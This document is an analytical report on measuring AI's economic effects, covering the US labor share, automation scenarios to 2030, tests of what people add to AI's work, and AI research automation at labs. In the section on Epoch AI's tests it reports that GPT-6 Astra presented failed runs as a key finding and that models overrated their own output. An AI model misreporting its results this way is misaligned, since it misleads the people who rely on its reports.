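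The forecaster should then report growth and dependence separately, because explosive growth can be more likely than an end to dependence on people. Suppose someone gives a 50 percent chance to no ceiling, 30 percent to a ceiling of 80 percent, and 20 percent to a ceiling of 40 percent. In the table of ceilings, growth peaks above 30 percent a year in the first two cases, so the chance of explosive growth is 80 percent. The chance that dependence ever ends is at most 50 percent, because it can end only if there is no ceiling.

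Varying the step from compute to tasks is also important. The table shows how long it would take to cross Davidson's gap at two rates of growth in effective compute, not counting any help from AI.

| Gap between 20 and 100 percent of tasks | Threefold growth a year | Tenfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2 years | 1 year |
| 10,000 times | 8 years | 4 years |
| 100 million times | 17 years | 8 years |

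Updating the compute trend halves the forecast time, but moving from the smallest plausible gap to the largest multiplies it by eight, so better data on chips can't make up for how little we know about what AI will be able to do with them.

The starting point of the gap is uncertain too. In Davidson's original settings, AI would do 1 percent of tasks only after training runs had become several powers of ten larger than those of 2023. The researcher who ran the ceiling experiments thought that AI at the time could already do more than 1 percent, even if companies were not yet using it that way. If so, the model was wrong about the only part of the scale that anyone could check.

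The shape of the mapping is also worth testing. Both models rank all tasks from easy to hard on a single scale, although AI has progressed much faster at writing and programming than at physical work. A simple alternative puts physical tasks in a long tail, as in the second experiment. *AGI Scenarios* varies a more basic assumption, whether the tasks people can do have a maximum complexity. Enough compute can eventually cover all of them if they do, but otherwise some human tasks will always be too complex for any given AI system, and people could stay essential however large training runs become.

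## Reading the labor share

The least certain step in the compute-based models is predicting which tasks AI will take over. Income data provide a partial check on this prediction because automation tends to lower the labor share.

The most widely quoted measure of the labor share covers US businesses outside farming. Each quarter the Bureau of Labor Statistics divides workers' compensation by the sector's value added in current dollars, as Nordqvist explains in *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* (2026). Compensation includes benefits, and value added is sales minus the supplies firms buy from each other.

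The labor share stayed roughly between 60 and 65 percent from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), a report on a speech by Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr. It peaked at 66.2 percent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, as Phillips shows in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). It fell from 53.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 52.8 percent in the second. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the third quarter at 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

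Small quarterly changes in the labor share mean little because the Bureau revises its figures. Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported the first-quarter share as 54.1 percent, 0.4 percentage points above the revised figure.

The newsletter post *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* by econjared points out that the share falls when productivity grows faster than inflation-adjusted pay. In the year to the third quarter, hourly pay still rose 0.7 percent after consumer price inflation, but output per hour rose 2.4 percent. That gap of 1.7 percentage points is enough to lower a share of 53.7 percent by about 0.9 percentage points. The exact effect depends on the prices of what businesses sell, which can rise faster or slower than consumer prices.

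### What the measure includes

Taxes have recently distorted the measure. Customers pay tariffs and sales taxes as part of the price, and the Bureau counts that money in value added even though neither workers nor owners keep it. The economist Joel Prakken removed these taxes in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) and found that labor's share fell from 69 percent in 2000 to 61 percent in 2022, but had not fallen since the release of ChatGPT.

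Suppose value added is $100, including $8 of these taxes and $54 of pay. If new tariffs add $1 to both prices and taxes, the Bureau's share drops from 54 to 53.5 percent, although workers still receive 58.7 percent of what is left after tax. Prakken's data end in the first quarter of 2026, and the official share fell another percentage point over the next two quarters. By the same arithmetic, tariff revenue would have had to rise by about 2 percent of value added in those six months to explain that drop.

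The income of the self-employed is harder to classify because it is partly pay and partly a return on what they own. The Bureau assumes their hourly pay matches that of employees. If employees average $40 an hour, a musician and a surgeon who each work 2,000 hours for themselves both count as earning $80,000 in pay, even if the musician made $30,000 and the surgeon $600,000.

Some owners are also employees of their own companies, and they can lower their taxes by taking profits instead of wages. Platypus Economics' *No, the K-shaped economy isn't over* notes that US tax rules require them to pay themselves a "reasonable wage," which leaves them a good deal of discretion. *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the corporate labor share would have fallen by a third less between 1978 and 2017 if businesses had kept the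 legal forms they used before a 1986 tax reform. If the change in legal form also explained a third of the fall that Prakken measured, it would account for less than 3 of the 8 points.

Depreciation has a large effect on the level of the labor share. The usual measure includes income that owners must spend to replace worn-out equipment. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) assumes that US capital is worth about 3.5 years of output and that 5 percent of it wears out each year. Depreciation then takes about 17.5 percent of output, so a labor share of 60 percent of output becomes 73 percent of what remains.

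AI could make this distinction more important, because chips wear out or become obsolete quickly. Suppose AI adds $10 to an economy that produces $100, and companies spend all of it replacing old chips. If workers still receive $60, the usual labor share falls from 60 to 55 percent. The share after depreciation stays at 73 percent, because neither workers nor owners have gained anything.

Software matters less. US national accounts treat it as an investment, so when a company pays programmers to write its own software, its measured output is higher and the labor share is lower than if the software counted as an expense. Jones and Tonetti put software at about 2 percent of output, so counting it as an expense would raise the Bureau's share by about 1 point. Also counting research, about 3.5 percent of US output, as an expense would bring the total increase to at most 3 points. The effect on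 the trend is smaller because businesses also paid for software and research in 2000.

Housing hardly affects the Bureau's series, which leaves out the rent that national accounts assume homeowners pay to themselves, but it does affect measures of the whole economy. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) divides employees' compensation by gross domestic income, which includes that rent. If the rent were 8 percent of income, leaving it out would raise the share from 49.6 to about 54 percent. This measure also counts none of self-employed people's earnings as pay.

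Profits from market power count toward the capital share even though they don't come from machines. A company with few competitors can raise its prices and keep the difference without needing fewer workers. Corporate profits have risen from 7.2 to 11.7 percent of US income since 1980, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026). Returning to the 1980 labor share would add $2 trillion a year to pay, or about 6 percent of output. Higher profits could therefore account for roughly 70 percent of the fall in the labor share. Market power probably explains less than that, because profits also include ordinary returns on investment.

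### Why the share fell

The labor share began falling about two decades before ChatGPT, so generative AI can't have started the fall. Barr said in the speech that changes in how statisticians assign income explain only part of the fall. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Barr listed three explanations from research: technology that reduces demand for workers, industries dominated by fewer companies, and weaker bargaining power. Axios adds globalization.

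Jayakumar (2026) quotes a study by the economist Loukas Karabarbounis that found declines in the labor share in other countries and in various industries, which makes a purely American cause less likely. US tax rules, for example, can explain some of the US decline but not the decline elsewhere. The same objection applies to the Cato Institute's *Capitalists of the World Aren't Uniting Against Workers*, which mainly blames US government policies that discourage people from changing jobs. Technology and globalization fit the international pattern better, though their effects are hard to separate because companies adopted computers and moved production abroad during the same years.

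The labor share has fallen faster since the pandemic, probably in large part because profits have risen. In Roytburg's *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the recent productivity gains to a decade of ordinary automation, restrained hiring and capital spending, and says they largely came before the AI boom. Profit margins reached a record 14.9 percent of output in the second quarter. Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan, found that the return on capital has been higher since the pandemic than before it, which also suggests that the change began before companies used much generative AI.

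Of these explanations, only the technology one involves machines taking over work. If workers lost income because companies raised prices or unions lost members, production still needs people as much as before. AI could also strengthen market power, as Barr warned, and the labor share would then fall by more than the amount of work AI had taken over.

Prakken nevertheless calls a falling labor share the "surefire marker" of AI agents. Prakken argues that agents can almost perfectly replace some workers, so as agents get cheaper, companies buy so many more that total spending on capital rises. That holds while companies are switching from people to agents. Once they have switched, cheaper agents can lower capital's share, as in Jones and Tonetti's simulations where people always keep some tasks.

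### The scenarios for 2030

In a working paper published by Anthropic, Korinek and colleagues include both effects in a model of the US economy. In the model, AI can take over or assist with work in cognitive occupations, which cover management, professional, sales and office jobs and employ 62 percent of workers. It can't do mainly physical jobs, such as those of electricians and cooks. The model sets σ at 0.5 and starts from a labor share of 60 percent.

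The authors compare three scenarios, to which they attach no probabilities. These are the assumptions for the start of 2030:

| Assumption | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of AI use that automates | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
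| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the amount of work done with AI. In the extreme scenario it is 30 percent of all the work people used to do, or about half of cognitive work. The model produces these results:

| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
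| Pay in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The 15-point fall in the labor share in the extreme scenario is the net result of three changes. AI automates 27 percent of the work people used to do, which by itself would cut the share from 60 to about 44 percent. But the automated work becomes cheaper, so more spending goes to the work people still do, and the share rises to 49 percent. Companies then want more chips and other equipment than suppliers can quickly provide, so the owners of that equipment can charge more for it, and the share drops to 45 percent.

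That last change could be temporary. With the same amount of automation, the labor share would be 49 percent if suppliers could provide any amount of capital at the usual price, and 41 percent if the supply of capital responded only a third as strongly as the authors assume. The labor share alone is therefore not enough to work out how much AI has automated.

In the extreme scenario, people still do 73 percent of their former work, some of it with AI's help. With σ at 0.5, output would fall to zero if they all stopped working. An economy can therefore grow by 15 percent a year and move 15 percent of its income from workers to owners while still depending completely on people. That dependence is partly built into the model, which leaves out advances in robotics. The analysis stops at 2030 largely because of that omission.

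The model can also give a rough estimate of AI's effect so far. The estimate assumes that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of tasks and that people used it for a tenth of that work. In the paper's equations, this lowers the labor share by 0.2 to 0.8 points compared with 2024. The Bureau's measure fell by one point between the first and third quarters of 2026 alone, so most of that drop probably had other causes. AI's effect could be somewhat larger than this estimate, because the 14 percent figure comes from records of how people use Claude at work and leaves out tasks for which they seldom use it.

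### A fall that levels off and one that continues

After 2030, the labor share would depend on whether AI kept taking over new tasks or mainly became cheaper at the ones it already did. The table extends the paper's labor-share equation beyond the published scenarios. It assumes that displaced workers have found other jobs and that the supply of capital has caught up. The columns show AI's cost per task relative to a worker's.

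| Work that AI has automated | 45 percent of the cost | 10 percent | 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 percent, as in the extreme scenario | 49% | 55% | 58% |
| 62 percent, all cognitive work | 35% | 48% | 56% |

If automation stops at the level of the extreme scenario, the labor share recovers most of its loss as AI gets cheaper. The work of people such as electricians and nurses becomes the scarce part of the economy, so a larger share of income goes to them.

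The labor share can also be higher when AI does more. It is 48 percent if AI does all cognitive work at a tenth of the cost, but 45 percent in the extreme scenario, where AI does about half of that work. Someone who looked only at the share would think AI had taken over more work in the extreme scenario.

When σ is 0.5, the labor share falls if the amount of automated work grows more than about half as fast as AI's cost declines. If the cost halves every year, automated work can grow by about 40 percent a year without lowering the labor share. For the share to fall toward zero, AI and robots have to keep taking over the remaining work, including physical work, faster than they get cheaper.

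### Pay in work that AI cannot do

Wages in jobs that AI can't yet do may give an earlier signal than the labor share. It could take years to see whether the share is leveling off, but a sharp rise in these wages would indicate that human work is already limiting output. Statisticians can also measure these wages by occupation, without deciding how to treat tariffs, depreciation or profits.

In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, between mid-2026 and 2030, pay outside the cognitive occupations grows after inflation by an average of about 2 percent a year in the modest case, 3.4 percent in the substantial case and 10.5 percent in the extreme case. Without AI, it grows by 1.7 percent a year. Only the extreme case would stand out clearly from ordinary changes in wages.

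The size of the increase also depends on how easily people change jobs. In the extreme scenario, pay in the other occupations is between 21 and 70 percent higher than without AI, depending on how quickly pay in cognitive jobs adjusts. Most office workers keep their jobs if they accept lower pay, but if their pay stays high, companies lay off more of them, and those who retrain as electricians or nurses hold down wages in those occupations.

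A fall in these wages could therefore mean that more people have entered the occupation or that machines have begun to do the work. Employment data can help distinguish between these causes. Suppose electricians' pay falls by 10 percent while the amount of wiring installed keeps growing. If there are more electricians than before, newcomers probably caused the fall. If there are fewer, and robots are installing the wiring, the occupation is losing its role as a bottleneck.

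Rising pay is weaker evidence about the future. Pay rose for British handloom weavers until the power loom took over their work. It can also rise for reasons unrelated to automation. For example, data center construction is increasing demand for electricians in 2026, but that demand could fade when construction slows. Childcare workers and nurses are better occupations to watch because they have little involvement in that construction.

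Average pay across all occupations is less useful. If suppliers were slow to provide capital in the extreme scenario, average pay would be 9 percent lower than without AI, even though people would still do most of their former work.

### How much to change a forecast

The forecast and the data need to be on the same scale, because the model starts from a labor share of 60 percent and the Bureau's share is 52.7 percent. The Bureau's share is therefore already below the 56.1 percent of the substantial scenario, which doesn't mean that the scenario has come true. If the Bureau's measure fell in the same proportion as the model's, it would be about 52 percent in early 2030 in the modest scenario, 49 percent in the substantial one and 40 percent in the extreme one.

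A steep fall in the labor share would mainly be evidence that AI's economic effects are large. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance to ordinary growth through 2035, 20 percent to rapid human-dependent growth and 10 percent to autonomous takeoff. The forecaster thinks the chance of a 10-point fall by 2030 is 5 percent with ordinary growth, 50 percent with human-dependent growth and 60 percent with takeoff. If the fall happens, the three probabilities become 18, 51 and 31 percent. Takeoff is three times as likely as before, but still less likely than human-dependent growth.

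A forecaster can compare those two outcomes directly with a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. In this example it is 60/50, or 1.2. The ratios below are rough judgments that compare takeoff with human-dependent growth. The last column shows the chance of takeoff for someone who initially thought the two equally likely.

| Observation | Likelihood ratio | New chance of takeoff |
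|---|---|---|
| The share moves by less than half a point in a quarter | 1 | 50% |
| The share falls 10 points by 2030 | 1.2 | 55% |
| Real pay in jobs AI can't do rises by more than 5 percent a year for two years | 0.7 | 41% |
| The share recovers for three years while AI use spreads and growth stays above 5 percent | 0.4 | 29% |
| The share falls below 30 percent, and pay and employment fall in jobs that AI could not do before, while output in those jobs rises | 5 | 83% |

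Multiplying all these ratios together would count some evidence twice, because some of the observations have the same cause. For example, a shortage of human labor can raise both electricians' pay and the labor share, so the second observation adds less evidence than its ratio suggests.

The labor share provides the strongest evidence when combined with pay, employment and output. On its own, it could fall below 30 percent for other reasons, such as very high profits or a shortage of chips, and a small group of people might still be essential.

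Under the Bureau's definition, a fall in the labor share from 51 to 49 percent deserves the same response as a fall from 53 to 51, though the first may get more attention in headlines. Daco doesn't consider 50 percent a floor, and in the task model nothing changes when the share crosses it. The whole-economy measure is already below 50 percent, mostly because of how it counts housing and the self-employed.

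## Measuring what people still contribute to AI's work

Income data can't show whether production would continue without a small group of essential workers. For a single task, a company can apply the removal test directly by comparing the output of people working with AI to the output of the AI alone. The difference is the human contribution. If that difference is zero or negative, people add nothing or make the output worse, and the task no longer depends on them.

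The comparison has to count the value of the output, including the cost of mistakes. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a day. The AI settles 970 of them correctly on its own and 995 with ten clerks checking its work. The clerks raise accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points, but if a correct settlement is worth $20 to the insurer and a wrong one costs $2,000, the insurer makes $9,900 a day with the clerks, before paying them, and loses $40,600 a day without them.

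Many published tests compare AI with people working alone, so they don't measure what people add to an AI's work. An AI that settles claims better than any clerk may still do better with a clerk's help, because the two make different mistakes.

### Chess

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but people could still help computers play better. In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament let people and computers enter in any combination. Two American amateurs with three computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov later wrote that the amateurs were good at getting their machines to look deeply into difficult positions, and that even a chess supercomputer was no match for a strong player with an ordinary laptop.

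The advantage of human–computer teams then faded. By the writer Kevin Kelly's count, these teams won 53 games in a 2014 freestyle tournament and programs playing alone won 42, though the totals also depend on how many of each took part. A program playing alone won a similar tournament in 2017. In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers, nearly every game now ends in a draw, so a person who found slightly better moves than the computer would rarely score more points.

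In chess, people could still add something to a computer's play for well over a decade after a computer first beat the world champion. This is only one case, and chess is unusually easy to automate because the rules never change, a program can practice against itself millions of times, and everybody agrees on who won. In most other work, people also decide what counts as success.

### Four indirect measures

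Companies rarely remove people from work as a test, so most of the evidence comes from records of ordinary AI use. A common measure is the delegation rate, the share of use in which a person hands AI a whole task instead of working on it with the AI. The Anthropic Economic Index estimates this rate from a sample of conversations with Claude. It classed 49 percent as automation in August 2025 and 45 percent that November. Claude did not get worse in those three months, so the drop probably reflects changes in who was using it and what they wanted. Among businesses that had connected Claude to their own software, the August figure was 77 percent.

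The delegation rate weights a one-line request the same as a long project. It also excludes anything that happens after the conversation ends. If a lawyer asks for a contract and then spends the afternoon correcting it, the task still counts as fully delegated.

METR's time horizon measures how long a task AI can finish unaided. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a curve to find the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its time horizon estimates are no longer reliable for the best models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

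A model can have a long time horizon and still need a lot of human checking. If it succeeds at half of 16-hour tasks, someone has to find out which half failed. Suppose it also succeeds at 80 percent of tasks that take about three hours. On the S-shaped curve that METR uses, it would reach 99 percent only at tasks of about five minutes. Estimates at the far end of a fitted curve are unreliable, but the gap between 16 hours and five minutes is large enough to matter to a company that can't tolerate mistakes.

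Another measure is the number of human interventions per task, though it doesn't capture how important each one is. An agent that builds websites might go from stopping for help ten times per site to stopping once, but still need a person to decide what the site should sell. The count can also fall because people have stopped watching the agent, or rise because they have started giving it harder work.

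The share of output that people accept without review has a similar problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured this share among pull requests in public code from 224 organizations working on AI. Pull requests are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they join the main program. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI, and below 30 percent for "fleet operators", who rely most heavily on agents.

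AI explains only part of these differences. The 8-point gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very active developers account for it. The fleet operators' rate was already low in early 2024, at about 50 percent, before the study could detect any AI-written pull requests. Even where AI did reduce review, the reason could be that the code no longer needs checking or that nobody has time to check it. A high review rate is just as ambiguous, since people may review work only because a law or company policy requires it.

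### Epoch AI's test of its own work

Epoch AI came closer to a direct test by giving AI models work that its own employees do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results by hand against a list of requirements, using the standard they apply to each other's work. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task to the model. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

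In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including the newest from both companies. None met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A forecaster who looked only at the index would have missed a large difference in how much human work each model still needed.

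The models mainly lacked judgment. In research tasks they recycled existing ideas, kept their first attempt and had trouble recognizing which findings were important. They also rated their own output above better work by people. They did best on more clearly defined work, and two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would.

In the October round described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then wrongly presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

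The November result is less absolute than it sounds, because Epoch removes tasks that AI has learned to do. It dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart on most first tries, and its staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch kept removing such tasks, models could fail every task in the test each year while people did less and less of the organization's work. The result also comes from a single small research group whose own staff did the grading.

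The scores don't measure how much people contribute either. A report that meets 82 percent of the requirements might need ten minutes of correction, or it might rest on a bad experiment and be worthless. As Hong and colleagues point out, a person still has to find and fix each mistake. Epoch could measure the contribution by recording how long that takes and comparing it with the time an employee would need to do the whole task.

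Other tests use different standards and get different results. An MIT study of 41 models found that AI usually meets a minimum standard but needs a person's help to produce good work, according to Fortune (2026). The Remote Labor Index uses a higher standard, counting a freelance project as automated only if human judges consider the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 automated 15.8 percent of projects, compared with 2.5 percent for the best agent when the index began. A claim that AI can do some percentage of tasks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what quality the researchers required.

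### Where the extra code went

Software provides the best evidence on what happens when AI produces far more work than people can check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output with AI within a year. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

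The total number of pull requests grew even faster, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company relied increasingly on AI reviewers, and people looked at a smaller share of the changes. The table uses 100 pull requests before the push as its baseline and applies the shares that He and colleagues report.

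| Pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by AI | 19 | 260 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the share they reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent because the number that went through without human review grew ninefold. Someone could use the same data to argue that the company needed its reviewers more than ever or that it was learning to do without them.

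Quality did not visibly decline. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and bug fixes were not unusually common after AI-written changes. This is some evidence that AI can take over part of the checking. However, those measures would miss security holes, service failures and code that becomes hard to maintain. People may also have concentrated their reviews on the riskiest changes, in which case the unreviewed changes are weak evidence of what would happen if people stopped reviewing altogether.

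A company could learn more by planting known mistakes in a random sample of changes and counting how many the AI reviewers miss but people catch. This would also show how carefully people check the changes they approve without comment. People approved about half of all pull requests this way, both before and after the push. Some of them presumably read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, and others probably approved it without reading it carefully.

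A pull request is still an early stage in producing software. Demirer and colleagues found that coding activity rose by as much as 180 percent while releases rose by 30 percent, and the gap persisted with more autonomous tools. With autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, lines of code rose by 228 percent and releases by 10 percent. With agents that write and edit code alongside the developer, lines of code rose by 741 percent and releases by 20 percent.

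The extra software also attracted few users. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four large app marketplaces since mid-2025, but no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. Only some of these limits, such as a shortage of reviewers, are evidence of dependence on human work. A shortage of customers with spare time would hold back an app just as much if machines had made it without human help.

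### Whether checking becomes the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this pattern to spread across the economy. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper and AI learns more, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. AI can therefore do more and more work that people can't afford to check, and the amount they can check limits how much of it is useful.

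Suppose an engineer needs 100 hours to design a footbridge and 20 hours to check someone else's design. In a working year of 2,000 hours, the engineer can design 20 bridges alone or check 100 that AI has designed. Even if the AI becomes a thousand times faster, the engineer can still check only 100 a year.

Companies could avoid the limit by skipping the checks. Catalini and colleagues think many will, since a company keeps the profit from faster work while other people bear much of the risk. Measured output would then rise even as more of it failed to do what anyone wanted. They call the extreme case a "Hollow Economy". This gives forecasters a reason to discount rapid growth in the amount of AI output until there is evidence that the output works.

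AI could do the checking too. If it did 18 of the 20 hours of work the engineer spends checking each bridge, the engineer could approve 1,000 bridges a year. Each would still need the engineer, but if AI could do the last two hours equally well, the task would no longer depend on people. This is most plausible where a machine can reliably test the result. Proof-checking software, for example, can verify every step of a mathematical proof written in a suitable form, although a person may still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended question.

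Catalini and colleagues answer that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the two share blind spots. Suppose an AI makes a mistake in 5 percent of its designs and an AI reviewer misses a tenth of those mistakes. If the misses are independent, 0.5 percent of designs get through with a mistake, and a second AI reviewer cuts that to 0.05 percent. But if a fifth of the mistakes come from a misunderstanding that every copy of the AI shares, 1 percent of all designs will contain mistakes that no number of extra copies will catch. A human reviewer who is slower and misses more mistakes overall could still be worth having if they don't share the misunderstanding.

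Epoch's finding that models preferred their own output to better human work suggests that this problem is real in 2026. It may not be permanent, because a company can use AI reviewers from different developers or test the product directly, for example by loading a bridge with weights before opening it. People share blind spots too, and an overworked reviewer who approves everything adds no protection. The theory from Catalini and colleagues rests on the assumption that verification stays tied to human time, which their critics dispute. The evidence from software supports the theory only for the present.

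Their paper also points to a way the human contribution could shrink without AI improving. Junior engineers learn to judge designs by making them. If AI does all the junior work, fewer people will be skilled enough to check it 20 years later. A test at that point might show that engineers add nothing to the AI's designs, and a forecaster could mistake a loss of human skill for progress in AI. To tell the two apart, the company should also record how well the AI does alone. If its error rate hasn't changed, the engineers have become worse at checking.

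### One person directing 500 agents

When AI does most of the work, human hours per unit of output can fall almost to zero while people remain essential. Suppose someone at a market research company directs five AI agents that each finish two reports a day. The person spends eight hours a day, or 48 minutes per report, choosing topics, answering the agents' questions and deciding which reports to send to clients.

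A few years later the same person directs 500 agents. They finish 1,000 reports a day, so output per person has risen a hundredfold, and each report takes only 29 seconds of human work. If the agents still can't tell which topics clients will pay for, the company will have nothing to sell soon after the person leaves. It depends on that person as much as it did with five agents, and would now lose a hundred times as much output.

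The same 29 seconds could also occur at a company that no longer needs anyone, where the agents would choose topics equally well by themselves and the person would only approve decisions that were already right. Payroll records and productivity statistics would be identical at the two companies. Their owners could find out which kind of company they had by giving the person three months off, letting the agents choose new topics, and counting how many reports clients still bought.

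## Checking how far AI research runs without people

AI research is the first place to look for AI that no longer depends on people. Nearly all of the work happens on computers, much of it is programming, which AI does unusually well, and the companies that build the models can use them before anyone else. AI that could improve itself unaided might also soon learn the tasks that still need people in other fields, including controlling robots. Forecasts based on the slow spread of steam or electricity would then place the large economic effects far too late.

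The direct test would be to send a laboratory's researchers home and see how much progress continued. Laboratories publish other figures instead. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for example, covers staff use of AI agents, researchers' use of time, the amount of code changed, the number of experiments run and the scores of the company's models on a capability index.

### What the laboratories report

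Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's October securities filing. Anthropic had reported a share of 80 percent in June, as cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic made the estimate by having its own models rate how far AI had automated each task.

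Models may be too generous when they rate other models' work, as Epoch AI found when it had models compare their own output with people's. But a constant bias can't explain the rise, because it would have inflated the February figure too. A more likely error is that the raters mistake a lot of help for leadership, which would inflate the figure more as researchers used Claude more. Anthropic could check this by having outside researchers rate a sample of the same tasks. Even a correct rating wouldn't show what the supervisors contributed. For example, Claude might have led a project that would have failed if a researcher hadn't stopped Claude from optimizing the wrong thing on the second day.

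Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reports a similar share of AI-written code but much less independence. By September, AI was completing 91.3 percent of its code changes, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026). Only 11.9 percent of its pull requests counted as fully autonomous, meaning AI finished them with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the other 88.1 percent, people set the direction, corrected the work or rewrote parts of it. The measure ignores how important each instruction was, so a pull request that needed three trivial instructions counts as less autonomous than one that needed a single decisive instruction.

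Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. Decrypt reported that Google attributed the new model's unusually high score to more computing power and organizational investment.

On November 29 the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, although it usually suggests AI that builds them alone. His account and the October report could both be true if AI's help became more important during the autumn. Otherwise the October report deserves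 more weight, because it rests on measurements and he was speaking in an interview. Both describe research that still involves people.

### Share of work, speed and dependence

Forecasters often confuse three quantities: the share of the work that AI does, the speed-up of the whole project, and the loss if people stopped working. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with each step starting only after the previous one ends. If AI makes 90 days of the work instantaneous and leaves the other 10 unchanged, the project becomes ten times faster. Further improvements in AI at those 90 days of work can't reduce the total below 10 days.

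Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here p is the share of the original time that AI affects, and k is how many times faster AI makes that part. If AI does the 90 days of work ten times faster rather than instantly, the project takes 19 days and the speed-up is 5.3.

The share p refers to time, so a laboratory can have AI write 90 percent of its code and gain little speed. Suppose programming takes 30 of the 100 days, and the rest goes to choosing questions, waiting for experiments and interpreting results. If AI instantly writes 90 percent of the code, it saves 27 days and makes the project only about 1.4 times faster.

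The loss if people stopped can be anything from nothing to everything at a given speed. The table compares three hypothetical laboratories.

| Laboratory | Share of original work AI does | Speed-up | Loss if people stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of the code | 27% | 1.4 times | 100% |
| People do only the last tenth | 90% | 10 times | 100% |
| AI does everything but waits for experiments | 100% | 2 times | 0% |

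The third laboratory is the one that no longer needs its staff, but someone who tracked only the speed-up would worry most about the second.

### How much faster Anthropic is moving

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They found that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it thought other causes had probably mattered in late 2025.

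Outsiders can't check the 80 percent estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The estimate also applies to well-specified tasks, where AI has improved fastest.

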